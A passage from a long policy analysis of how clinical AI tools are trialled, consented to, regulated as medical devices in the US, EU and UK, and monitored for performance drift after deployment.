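A second study of an almost identical tool began in the same clinics four days after the first ended. Its sponsor, the health organisation PATH (2025), called it a Phase 3 randomised controlled trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers, enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Treatment failures included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as missed diagnoses.

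Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had sized the trial to detect a halving of failures, so they could not rule out a smaller benefit. Clinicians with the tool again kept better records.

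The same ethics committee approved this study, but here research assistants obtained written consent from every patient before the consultation. An independent safety board examined the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the study. Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit.

Only the second study asked each patient for consent, probably because it recruited patients and telephoned them on days 3 and 14 specifically for research, whereas the first relied on what Penda already did. Randomisation cannot explain the difference, because both studies randomised clinicians.

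Requiring consent limited the trial. The first study covered about four times as many visits in slightly less time. The trial also excluded people who could not consent because of impaired mental capacity, so its results may not apply to them. But the trial provides better evidence of what happened to patients, because it lost fewer than 1% of them to follow-up, while more than 60% of those in the first study did not respond to the follow-up call.

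### When can a hospital do without individual consent?

A patient in a live pilot may have to consent to care that uses the tool, to random assignment, and to the use of their records for research. A committee can waive consent for one of these without waiving it for the others.

In the UW Health trial, patients agreed to the recording as part of ordinary care, and clinicians consented to the research. The hospital had already bought the AI scribe for clinical use, so the review board judged that the research posed no more than minimal risk and used its expedited procedure.

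A comparison of two wordings of an established alert should meet the Common Rule's conditions for waiving informed consent, including minimal risk. A study of a new alert is less likely to meet them, because nurses may come to rely on the alert and overlook a patient it fails to flag. If the review board counts only the risk the research adds, a hospital can make almost any study look safe by announcing that it will deploy the tool anyway. The board should therefore ask whether the hospital would have deployed the tool without the study.

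Individual consent is less useful when a hospital assigns the alert to whole wards. A patient who refuses can keep their records out of the analysis but cannot easily avoid being treated by nurses who use the alert. Asking that patient to consent to the allocation would offer a choice the hospital cannot honour. It would be more honest to give patients clear notice and a right to withhold their data.

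In England, section 251 support covers only the use of confidential records. It does not authorise anyone to enrol patients in a trial.

#### Emergencies

Consent is hardest to obtain in an emergency department. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a tool in Singapore that estimates a patient's risk of dying. Singapore allows a waiver of consent for emergency trials only if two senior physicians certify it. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues consider this unworkable in a busy department. They also expect the sickest patients to be the least likely to consent, which would bias the results, and fear that the trial procedures would delay triage. They therefore support a six-month silent test, then gradual introduction with continuing evaluation, instead of a randomised trial.

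Their practical objections are good reasons not to randomise individual patients, but are weaker against randomising shifts or whole departments, which would avoid most of the delay. They also object that nurses' judgement affects how the score works in practice, but clinicians in the Nairobi trial used their judgement too, and the researchers could still compare the groups.

Under the scheme proposed in Singapore, a score below 26 out of 59 would suggest moving the patient to a less urgent category, although the nurse could refuse. A comparison would be valuable because a patient who is unlikely to die within a month may still need urgent treatment. If consent rules prevent a trial of this change but allow the department to introduce it for everyone, they don't protect patients very well.

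### Are clinicians research subjects too?

Under the Common Rule, a person is a research subject if investigators obtain information about them for research by intervening or interacting with them. Clinicians in a trial of an AI scribe qualify because the main results concern their workload and exhaustion. Nurses can also be subjects in a trial of an alert if the researchers study how each nurse responds.

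Practice on clinicians' consent varies. Clinicians gave consent in the UW Health trial and the second Nairobi study. In the first Nairobi study, clinicians gave written consent only for an anonymous survey. Yet Penda's managers tracked how often each clinician left a red warning unresolved and told clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. This monitoring may be ordinary management, but it also helped produce the results of a research study.

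US review boards have classified closely related work on AI scribes differently. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that the board at the University of California, Davis, decided that a pilot assessing the quality of AI-written notes was not human subjects research. The same board reviewed and approved interviews with physicians about a scribe, and the physicians gave verbal consent, according to *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*. *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* reports that Stanford's board classed similar interviews as quality improvement that needed no such consent.

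Clinicians' consent matters because the organisation running the pilot is often their employer. A doctor who makes more errors than colleagues, or admits to exhaustion, may worry about who will see the results. A hospital can require its staff to use a tool, as it can require them to use a new record system, but it should let them refuse to be studied. It should also keep individual clinicians' research results from managers unless patients are in danger.

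### Trials of AI that works without a clinician

Penda's leaders were willing to try AI Consult widely partly because clinicians made every final decision. Autonomous AI lacks that safeguard, since it gives a screening result or recommendation without a specialist checking it at the time.

In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked 14 American experts how research ethics should apply to autonomous AI tools. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers successive rounds of questions to find out where its members agree. Their example was software that checks eye photographs of young people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a form of retinal damage. For an earlier study, *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 investigators running trials of AI for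 the same disease.

The panel made nine recommendations:

1. Describe the training and validation data, and how they differ from the patients in the trial.
2. Check for bias before deployment, and define what difference between groups would require action.
3. Test the tool in the kinds of clinic that will use it.
4. Identify inequalities that could affect the results, and plan how to reduce them.
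5. Involve patients, clinicians or community representatives in the design.
6. Explain in consent documents what the AI does and whether anyone may reuse the patient's data.
7. Compare the tool with current care, including its effects on patients.
8. Check whether patients can get the follow-up care that the AI recommends.
9. Consider whether the tool would shift costs to patients, clinics or poorer health systems.

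The panellists disagreed about whether evaluating AI differs much from evaluating other treatments. Most items on the list would improve any trial. The eighth is the most demanding, because trials of screening tools often measure only accuracy and investigators may not control whether patients can see an eye specialist.

*The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (Sullivan, 2026) argues that a trial should judge the whole care pathway. For retinopathy, the pathway runs from the photograph to the specialist's examination and any treatment. The trial should compare the new pathway with the existing one, including waiting times and missed appointments. It should also record what the new pathway loses. For example, a doctor looking for retinopathy may notice a swollen optic nerve, which software built to find one disease may not report.

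Sullivan also thinks the recommendations leave investigators too much freedom. A protocol should state in advance how large a difference between groups would lead the team to restrict or withdraw the tool, who pays for follow-up care, and which software updates require new testing. This correction is useful because a team can promise to "assess bias" without committing to act on what it finds.

Judging the pathway is right in principle but can require very large trials. Agweyu and colleagues report estimates that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare outcomes such as death or hospital admission. For retinopathy, the proportion of patients who reach a specialist after a positive result is a more practical measure, and a much better indicator of benefit than the software's accuracy.

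### Do the rules penalise careful evaluation?

Suppose two British hospitals buy the same new deterioration alert. The first switches it on for everyone and never checks whether it helps. The second switches it on in half of its wards, chosen at random, and compares deaths between the two groups. The second hospital is much more likely to need research approval, even though it exposes fewer of its patients to the untested alert and is more likely to discover any harm the alert does.

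Horwitz and colleagues say that health systems typically introduce programmes wholesale and rarely evaluate them formally. UCLA Health similarly says that many health systems are adopting AI scribes without rigorous tests. Neither observation proves that ethics review is the cause, since evaluation also requires money and statisticians. NYU's team, for example, costs just under $350,000 a year. But the rules do give the second hospital a reason to choose its first wards by convenience, because doing so would reduce the paperwork, even though it would make the comparison worse.

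The best defence of the rules is that a trial can create a conflict of interest that a simple rollout doesn't. Even if early results suggest that the alert saves lives, investigators may want to leave the control wards without it for another three months to finish the comparison. A committee can require a rule for stopping early. This is a good reason to review the second hospital's plan, but it doesn't justify the lack of scrutiny of the first. The first hospital still has to follow medical device law and its own safety procedures, but it can satisfy those procedures without finding out whether patients do better.

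How much the rules discourage evaluation depends on what reviewers require. UW Health's trial went through expedited review and still started on schedule. The Nairobi studies suggest that individual consent is usually a larger burden than review. Committees could therefore remove much of the disincentive by waiving consent for low-risk comparisons while still reviewing the design.

The objection is strongest when the risk is low and the practice is already accepted. A British hospital that wants to run a randomized comparison of two wordings of a proven alert may need research approval, even though a manager could adopt either wording on every ward without it. NYU's approach is better for such cases, but it is a poor answer for a new deterioration alert, because both hospitals are exposing patients to something unproven. In that case, it would be more useful to require the first hospital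 to plan a credible comparison before it switches the alert on.

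## When does medical device law treat a test as a clinical investigation?

A hospital that correctly classes its pilot as quality improvement can still break medical device law. If the software is a medical device, a study of its safety, performance or effectiveness in people is a clinical investigation, whatever the hospital calls it.

A test can therefore count as research but not as a clinical investigation under device law, or the reverse. UCLA's randomised trial of AI scribes was clearly research, but software that only drafts clinical notes is usually not a medical device. A hospital that switches on an uncleared deterioration alert in two wards and compares deaths may fall outside the Common Rule if it wants the results only for its own use, but it is still studying a device's effectiveness in patients.

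### Which software counts as a device?

In the US, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device in 2016. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
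- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition. A deterioration alert may fail it too, because repeated measurements of vital signs can count as a pattern. The alert may also fail the last condition, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, takes the view that clinicians making urgent decisions lack time to check a program's reasoning.

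The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation counted as a device, even if clinicians could check its reasons. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Some tools that give non-urgent advice benefit from this change, but software that reads medical images or issues urgent alerts remains regulated. Software covered by the new policy is still legally a device, so a review board cannot treat the guidance as proof that a study involves no device.

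In Britain, software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or treating disease, falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as the MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* explains. AI scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not devices, according to MHRA guidance reported by the health technology publication HTN in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

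This boundary may change, because the MHRA has promised to consult in 2027 on which AI products are devices and how to classify them. The regulations let manufacturers declare their own products Class I, the lowest risk class. HTN reports that an official commission found many AI products had entered the market this way, leaving the risks poorly understood.

### American investigations and the question of risk

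The main US rules are in Part 812 of the FDA's regulations. They define an investigation as a clinical investigation or research, involving one or more subjects, to determine whether a device is safe or effective. A subject is a person on whom or on whose specimen the device is used, or a control, so a person can be a subject without the device touching them. The drafters had laboratory tests in mind and did not mention records. But a program that predicts a collapse from a patient's record resembles a test that analyses their blood, which is a good reason to treat the patient as a subject.

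Riskier investigations need more oversight. A study of a significant-risk device needs approval from both a review board and the FDA, which has 30 days to respond to an application. A device carries significant risk if it could seriously harm a subject's health, safety or welfare, for example because doctors will use it for an important diagnosis. If the sponsor considers the risk nonsignificant, it explains why to the review board. If the board agrees, the study can go ahead without an application to the FDA, but the sponsor must still obtain consent, monitor the study and keep records.

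Whether a deterioration alert poses significant risk should depend on what staff do when it doesn't fire. If nurses keep taking observations on the usual schedule, the alert is an extra check, and a patient it misses is roughly as well off as they would have been without it. If the hospital uses the alert to decide which patients need fewer observations, a missed case could be fatal. The same software could therefore carry nonsignificant risk in one pilot and significant risk in another.

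Some investigations are exempt from most of Part 812. One exemption covers a cleared device that the hospital uses as its label indicates. Another covers a diagnostic device if the test is non-invasive, requires no risky sampling and puts no energy into the body, and if clinicians don't use the result for diagnosis unless an established method confirms it.

Silent testing fits the diagnostic exemption well because nobody uses the output to diagnose anyone. Live testing of a deterioration alert fits it badly because the alert predicts something that has not happened yet, so no established test can confirm the prediction when the nurse has to decide what to do. Software that marks a possible fracture on an X-ray is easier to exempt, provided a radiologist reads every image.

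A study exempt from Part 812 is still subject to the FDA's separate requirements for review boards and informed consent. Those requirements lack the Common Rule's exemption for secondary research on records, so a study that is exempt under the Common Rule may need to comply fully with the FDA's rules. Since January 2024, however, the FDA has allowed review boards to waive consent for minimal-risk investigations, on conditions close to those in the Common Rule.

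### European investigations before and after CE marking

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a clinical investigation as any systematic investigation involving one or more human subjects that assesses a device's safety or performance. The rules that apply depend on the study's purpose and whether the device already has a CE mark.

A company that needs evidence for a CE mark must apply to the national authority to run the study, and an ethics committee can stop it. For low-risk devices and non-invasive medium-risk ones, the study can usually begin once the authority confirms that the application is valid and complete. For higher-risk devices, the authority must first authorise the study. A deterioration alert could fall into the highest class, because the regulation classifies decision software by the harm a wrong decision may cause, and a missed collapse can be fatal.

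A study that uses a CE-marked device for its intended purpose faces much lighter requirements than a study of a device without the mark. The sponsor must notify the authority 30 days ahead only if the study adds procedures that are invasive or burdensome for the patient. Comparing wards with and without a CE-marked alert would seldom add such procedures. If the hospital uses the alert for a purpose the manufacturer did not intend, such as adapting an adult tool for children, the stricter rules for devices without a CE mark apply.

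The regulation also covers studies that nobody intends to use for a CE mark, which includes much university research. These studies must meet a shorter set of requirements, including ethics review and informed consent, and each country can add requirements of its own.

The EU device regulation has stricter consent rules than the American ones. It provides for emergencies and for people who cannot consent, but it has no general waiver for studies of minimal risk. EU law on drug trials allows simplified consent in some trials that assign whole groups of patients to approved medicines, but the device regulation has no equivalent for trials that randomise whole wards to an alert.

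### Tools that a hospital makes for itself

A hospital that builds its own alert may avoid most of the EU regulation through an exception for devices made and used within one health institution. The hospital cannot transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. The device must meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must work under a quality management system, publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its use. The hospital must also explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.

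That last condition is the hardest for an AI team to meet. Several companies sell deterioration alerts, so a hospital has a poor case if its only reason is that it prefers its own. Silent testing would help its case by showing that the commercial products miss many of its deteriorating patients. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the regulation to loosen the conditions for in-house devices.

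The British exception is broader. According to the MHRA, a device that a healthcare organisation makes for its own patients and never supplies to another legal entity has not been placed on the market, so the 2002 regulations do not apply. An NHS trust is one legal entity, however many hospitals it runs, but it loses the exception if it gives the alert to a neighbouring trust, even free of charge. The trust must also notify the MHRA of a clinical investigation if it hopes to commercialise the tool later.

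US law has no comparable exception for hospitals. It excuses licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice, but that rule does not obviously cover a hospital that builds software for hundreds of staff.

Work covered by one of these exceptions may still be research. A British trust that compares its own alert with usual care to learn whether such alerts save lives may not have to notify the MHRA, but it still needs research approval.

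### When must the MHRA know about a study?

In Great Britain, a manufacturer must notify the MHRA at least 60 days before starting a clinical investigation of a device that has neither a CE mark nor its British equivalent, the UKCA mark. The same applies if the study would use a marked device for a new purpose. The MHRA can object during those 60 days. The study also needs a favourable opinion from a Research Ethics Committee. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation instead.

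The British rules come from older EU directives, which say that an investigation aims to check that a device performs as intended under normal conditions of use and to find any side effects. It is debatable whether a silent test fits this description. Hiding the output is not a normal condition of use, but the manufacturer may be running the test to show that the product works on current patients. A company that wants to use the results to obtain a mark should ask the MHRA before starting the test.

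The table compares the usual position for software that counts as a device.

| Study | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test of a tool not yet authorised for sale | Review board approval; FDA approval too if the risk is significant | Application to the national authority; ethics review | Notice to the MHRA; ethics review |
| Study of an authorised tool for its intended purpose | Exempt from most of Part 812; review board rules still apply | Notice only if it adds invasive or burdensome procedures; national ethics rules may apply | No notice to the MHRA |
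| Study of an authorised tool for a new purpose | As for an unauthorised tool | As for an unauthorised tool | As for an unauthorised tool |
| A hospital's own tool, used only there | No general exception | Exception with strict conditions | No notice unless the hospital hopes to commercialise it |

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains two exclusions for research. One covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

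Training a model on old records therefore falls outside the Act, but a live pilot generally falls under it. The hospital could hardly rely on the exclusion for pure research if nurses are also using the alert to treat patients, because research must be the only purpose. The exclusion is as strict about mixed purposes as the Belmont Report, but it has the opposite effect, since any element of care brings the system back under the Act.

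The Act has its own procedure for real-world tests of certain high-risk systems. The developer submits a plan to the authorities, registers the test and obtains informed consent. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of the same length, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. The procedure covers listed uses, including emergency patient triage, so a triage tool that is also a medical device may have to satisfy both the Act and device law. For most other medical devices, the Act leaves testing to device law.

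The Act's original text applied its high-risk requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, and opening the real-world testing procedure to medical devices. A month later, its proposal on medical devices included a change that would stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to most of them. Developers planning a European study need to check which of these changes apply on the day the study starts.

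### Staged authorisation in the UK

All these systems are designed for devices that are first tested and then authorised. The UK is considering a stage in between. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body of clinicians, regulators and technology specialists. It published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

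One proposal is that the MHRA should introduce staged authorisation. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that British learner drivers must display. Hospitals would use new models under "close supervision and tight guardrails", and the models would receive fuller authorisation only after evidence from real use showed that they were safe and performed well. The stated aim is to give UK patients "world-first access" to promising models.

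HTN adds that deployment would be through partnerships with healthcare providers that can demonstrate enough "AI readiness", with additional risk controls. The evidence would support an application for full authorisation.

In March the Commission discussed papers on accrediting AI-ready providers and letting them deploy earlier-stage systems. According to the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026), the chair stressed that the proposals were meant to provoke discussion and were "not under active development". Members first wanted definitions of "AI readiness" and "novel" AI. They also said that early access should not reduce the manufacturer's responsibility to show that its system is safe and improves patients' outcomes. They added that the scheme would need fast ways to resolve disputes so that long court cases did not interrupt it.

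A pilot called the Innovative Devices Access Pathway is a modest precedent for staged authorisation. Under it, the MHRA (2025) could grant controlled patient access to a device that met an unmet clinical need but had not been through a full conformity assessment. Staged authorisation would apply a similar idea to new AI models, and the Commission's announcement does not limit it to unmet needs.

On 6 October the government accepted every recommendation, but on this one it committed only to "exploring new staged authorisation pathways", according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). It will publish a roadmap with timelines and responsibilities by spring 2027. For now, a company with an unmarked alert must follow the ordinary rules on clinical investigations.

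#### The AI Airlock

The MHRA opened applications for the third phase of the AI Airlock on the same day. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which developers and regulators work through problems with real products before the rules are settled. The third phase focuses on monitoring and managing devices after release. The MHRA planned to select the first participants in November, and the Airlock has three more years of government funding.

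Taking part in the Airlock does not authorise a product, and it need not involve patients. In an earlier project on a language-model tool, described on an NHS website for developers, the team used scenarios to examine how a manufacturer might replace the underlying model with a newer version. If a later project tests a product on patients, calling it a sandbox does not determine whether the test is research, and neither does calling it "quality improvement". On 23 November, the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) announced a separate sandbox that will explore how to evaluate the safety of digital mental health technologies.

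### Would patients in the supervised stage be receiving care or taking part in research?

Under the definitions now in use in the UK, a hospital using an alert with provisional authorisation would usually be both providing care and doing research. A nurse who examines a patient in response to the alert is giving direct care. But the hospital is also using the tool to generate evidence that will determine whether other hospitals can have it. That evidence has to hold beyond the first few sites, and generating such evidence is very close to the HRA's definition of research.

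The regulator could require the scheme's evidence as a condition of use, as it requires manufacturers to monitor products on the market, but that would be a weak reason to deny that the scheme is research. Companies run most drug trials because regulators demand the results, and those trials are still considered research.

Parliament or ministers could change the regulations so that provisional authorisation counts as authorisation. Supervised use might then no longer be an investigation that the manufacturer has to notify. But a tool of uncertain value would still be influencing patients' care, as in a clinical investigation today, so a change in device law should not by itself decide what patients are told or whether an ethics committee reviews the plan.

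The announcements of September and October do not specify which class the supervised stage belongs to, who would review it or whether patients could decline. In its feedback to the Commission, the HRA (2026) had asked more broadly for greater clarity about when AI-related activities count as research and how research governance fits with other regulation. Its chief executive, Matt Westmore, welcomed the report for recognising the "increasingly blurred boundaries between research, innovation and clinical care", though recognising this does not settle which process a hospital should follow. After the government's response, he said in the HRA's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) that the arrangements must remain "clear, proportionate and connected".

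The Commission recommended a proportionate way of keeping patients informed about the use of AI in their care, which patients had asked for. Patients in the supervised stage also need to know that the tool is still being evaluated. The comparison with learner drivers supports this, because an L-plate warns everyone else on the road that the driver is still learning.

Telling patients that a model is provisional may be uncomfortable. The Health Foundation, a research charity, held workshops for the Commission with 78 members of the public. The MHRA reports that accuracy was their top priority and human oversight a critical condition. A provisional model has human oversight, but the provisional stage is partly meant to establish how accurate the model is in ordinary use. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs say that the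 system should keep out technologies that are "unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready". Staged authorisation therefore needs a definition of "ready" that a model can meet before all the evidence has been collected.

The quality of that evidence matters as much as how the law classifies it. Hospitals that qualify as AI-ready will have better data systems and more staff to supervise the tool, so a model that succeeds there may fail elsewhere. Supervised use without a comparison group would also have the weaknesses of any uncontrolled pilot. If the MHRA asks for a comparison, particularly a randomised one, the work would clearly include research under the HRA's rules.

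Conditional approval of medicines is a partial model for staged authorisation. Regulators sometimes let doctors prescribe a promising drug while the company completes further trials. Patients who are prescribed the drug are getting care, and those who join the trials also consent to research. Staged authorisation could separate care from research in the same way if hospitals may use the tool on patients whose data do not go into the study. If hospitals may use the tool only on condition that they collect evidence on every patient they use it for, the two cannot be separated, and the study needs ethics review even where a committee agrees that individual consent is impracticable.

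That review need not be a separate process. The MHRA and the research ethics service already assess drug trials through one combined application. They could use a similar arrangement for provisional AI to settle the device controls, the notice to patients and the manufacturer's access to records before the first ward starts using the tool.

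## Is monitoring a deployed system part of care?

Once a deterioration alert is in routine use, the hospital's computers log every risk score, every alert and what staff did next. Nurses use the log to look after patients, managers use it to judge the service, manufacturers use it to find faults, and researchers want it for their studies. Whether using the log counts as care depends on who reads it and what they want to learn.

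### Four uses of one log

In the simplest case, a nurse checks why the alert fired for a patient on her ward. This counts as direct care in the UK and as treatment under HIPAA, so she needs no further permission.

The HRA's definition of direct care, as given in the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *All developers' guidance*, includes local audit, handling adverse incidents and measuring outcomes. To count as direct care, this work must be done by registered professionals who have a legitimate relationship with the patients, together with their teams. A ward's doctors can therefore rely on implied consent to count the collapses that the alert missed among their own patients.

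However, the HRA does not count service evaluation or "pre- or post-deployment testing or development of technology" as direct care. The boundary is awkward because a consultant who counts missed collapses is auditing care, while an engineer who makes the same count to check that the software still works is arguably testing technology. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which wrote another page of the same guidance, describes routine monitoring of a tool's performance as service evaluation. Neither audit nor service evaluation needs research approval, so the label matters mainly for access to records, and it is safest for the care team to do the count.

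Manufacturers of medical devices have their own legal duty to monitor them, investigate problems and report serious incidents to the MHRA. With software, the harm is usually indirect. For example, a remote monitor in a care home might miss an abnormal pulse and so delay treatment. A manufacturer's surveillance does not become research merely because it is systematic. But the manufacturer's duty does not oblige a hospital to hand over confidential records, and the company's staff are not part of the care team.

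The fourth use is analysis meant to produce general knowledge or a new product, which is usually research.

| Use of the log | Class in England | Basis for using confidential records in England | Usual basis under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one patient's result | Direct care | Implied consent | Treatment |
| Auditing local performance | Direct care if the care team does it; otherwise usually service evaluation | Implied consent for the care team; explicit consent or section 251 for others | Health care operations |
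| The manufacturer's safety surveillance | The company's legal duty, outside direct care | Usually explicit consent or section 251, unless the data are anonymous | Disclosure to the manufacturer for device safety |
| Analysis for general knowledge or a new product | Usually research | Explicit consent or section 251 | Authorisation, waiver or limited data set |

### How an alert can get worse without changing

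Performance drift is a change over time in how well a model works, caused by changes in the patients or the data. Suppose an alert for deteriorating patients relies heavily on a fast pulse. It catches 90% of those who do not take beta blockers but only 50% of those who do, because these drugs slow the heart. If the hospital then opens a heart unit, where many patients take beta blockers, the alert will miss a larger share of deteriorating patients across the hospital.

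| Patients who deteriorated | Share the alert catches | Number last year | Caught | Number this year | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not taking beta blockers | 90% | 80 | 72 | 40 | 36 |
| Taking beta blockers | 50% | 20 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| All | | 100 | 82 | 100 | 66 |

The alert's sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it catches, has fallen from 82% to 66%, although nobody has changed the software and it works as well as before within each group.

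The hospital would not discover this by checking how promptly nurses respond to alerts, because the missed patients never set one off. Useful monitoring needs data on everyone the system assesses, so that someone can find the patients who deteriorated without an alert and compare them by group.

Sensitivity can also appear to fall because the alert is helping. When staff prevent a collapse, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, warn that hospitals can mistake such a change for drift. If nurses had acted on last year's 82 correct alerts quickly enough to prevent 40 collapses, the records would show 60 collapses, of which the alert caught 42, for an apparent sensitivity of 70%. The alert would still have missed only 18 patients, but a manager who looked only at the fall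 from 82% to 70% might switch it off.

### Why a duty of care may require monitoring

A hospital that installs an alert encourages nurses to rely on it, and some will be reassured when it doesn't fire. If the hospital never checks whether that reassurance is still justified, patients bear the risk. The manufacturer can't easily check instead, because it usually doesn't know what happened to each patient.

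NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, updated in July 2026, applies this reasoning to AI scribes. It tells hospitals to monitor a scribe's performance themselves and to collect and analyse their data independently of the manufacturer. It also warns that an NHS trust may have a "non-delegable" duty of care, meaning it cannot pass the duty to its supplier. NHS England concedes that there is little case law on liability for AI, so it is uncertain whether a court would find a hospital negligent for failing to monitor. But a hospital that knew performance could drift and did not check would have a weak defence.

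A hospital's duty to monitor a deployed system does not by itself make the monitoring direct care, just as a duty to test Streams did not by itself make the Royal Free's tests direct care. But the hospital has a stronger case for calling the work direct care after deployment, because staff are now using the tool to treat the patients whose records they are checking.

### When does monitoring turn into research?

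The Health Research Authority warns that intentions can change over time. This applies especially to monitoring, because it has no natural end and keeps producing interesting results.

If an audit shows that the alert misses patients on beta blockers, checking more of the hospital's own records to confirm and fix the problem is still local work. If the team then asks whether similar alerts miss such patients everywhere, it has a new hypothesis and is trying to produce generalisable knowledge. In England, the team then needs research approval, even though the data are the same.

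A comparison group is another sign that monitoring may have become research. The hospital might switch off the alert in randomly chosen wards to find out whether it still prevents collapses. In the UK, that makes the project research, even if its original purpose was to monitor safety. Comparing this year's results with last year's does not make it research, but gives weaker evidence.

Monitoring that pools data from several hospitals can be audit or research, depending on its purpose. National clinical audits combine records from many hospitals to check whether each one meets a standard, and hospitals could compare their alert's sensitivity in the same way. If they instead combine their records to discover which kinds of patient such alerts miss, they are probably doing research.

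Sending records to a company for training changes both the purpose and the recipient. Under the UK GDPR, an organisation can sometimes reuse data it collected itself if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The AI and Digital Regulations Service guidance says that a company cannot rely on this rule for data a hospital collected. The company needs its own lawful basis, and the hospital needs a basis in confidentiality law for sharing the records.

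A hospital can handle most of these changes by writing down what its monitoring is for and who will see the data, then checking any new question against that statement before running the analysis. If the hospital waits until somebody wants to publish, a committee can no longer influence how the team collected the data or what the team told patients.

### Evidence from routine use

Poursoltan and colleagues, who work at the University of California San Diego, propose that hospitals should plan to produce evidence whenever they deploy AI. They use the term *real-world evidence* for evidence from the data that routine use generates. Published in November 2026, their proposal matches the method to the way the hospital uses the tool:

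- During silent testing, the hospital can measure accuracy, differences between groups and the expected number of alerts.
- When a clinician reviews each output before acting, it can measure what the clinician changed or rejected, how long the review took and what happened to the patient.
- When the system acts first and staff check afterwards, the important question is whether they find errors in time to correct them.
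- When the system does a task by itself and refers only difficult cases to staff, the hospital should also measure how much work those cases create.

The third arrangement combines care and monitoring. A nurse who reviews an automated triage decision an hour later may still be able to help that patient, so her review is direct care, while counting her corrections over six months is audit.

Poursoltan and colleagues prefer randomisation where it is ethical and feasible, but also suggest methods that use ordinary records. One is *regression discontinuity*. If an alert fires at a score of 60, patients scoring 59 and 61 are nearly alike, but only those scoring 61 trigger it. A difference in their outcomes is evidence that the alert has an effect. A British hospital could use this method without assigning patients to groups, so it would avoid the strict rule on randomisation. However, the result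 applies only to patients near the threshold, and those at much higher risk may benefit more or less than they do.

The proposal has limits beyond those of silent testing. Clinicians' corrections are an imperfect standard because a doctor who changes little in a draft may have found it good or may not have read it carefully. In an earlier study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures from records, human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the software and the staff. Poursoltan and colleagues also say that regulatory decisions and high-stakes claims about reliability may need standardised measurements, independent judges or specially collected data.

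The term "real-world evidence" can cover both research questions about safety and effectiveness and local decisions about improving a service. That makes sense scientifically, since the same analysis can serve both, but hospitals cannot use the term to decide what approval they need. They have to classify each question separately as research or service improvement.

### Recalibration, retraining and planned changes

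When a hospital finds real drift, the smallest correction is to recalibrate the model. If 15% of the patients given a 10% risk deteriorate, the hospital can adjust the scale so that the predicted risk matches the observed rate. It can also lower the score at which the alert fires, which will catch more patients but also cause more false alarms. Tuning a model to one hospital's patients counts as service improvement in the UK and quality improvement in the US. With a commercial device, the hospital should stay within the settings the manufacturer allows, because further changes may give it the manufacturer's legal duties.

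Recalibration would not fully solve the beta blocker problem, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients, and those on beta blockers would still rank too low. Retraining on new records can correct the ranking. Whether retraining counts as care or research depends on who does it and why, as with the first training.

Retraining also carries a risk that the first training did not. The new records show the 40 patients whose collapse the nurses prevented simply as patients who never collapsed. A model trained on those records without adjusting for this will rate their warning signs as low risk, so the new version may fail to alert nurses to similar patients. The team needs to record who received treatment because of an alert and account for this in the analysis.

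Device regulators ask whether an update makes the product materially different. In Great Britain, the manufacturer must assess every update before release and restore performance if it drops below an acceptable level. Fixing a bug is a minor change, but automating a decision that the user used to make is significant, and the approved body that oversees the device must agree to a planned change of this kind beforehand. Low-risk devices that manufacturers assess themselves have no approved body overseeing them.

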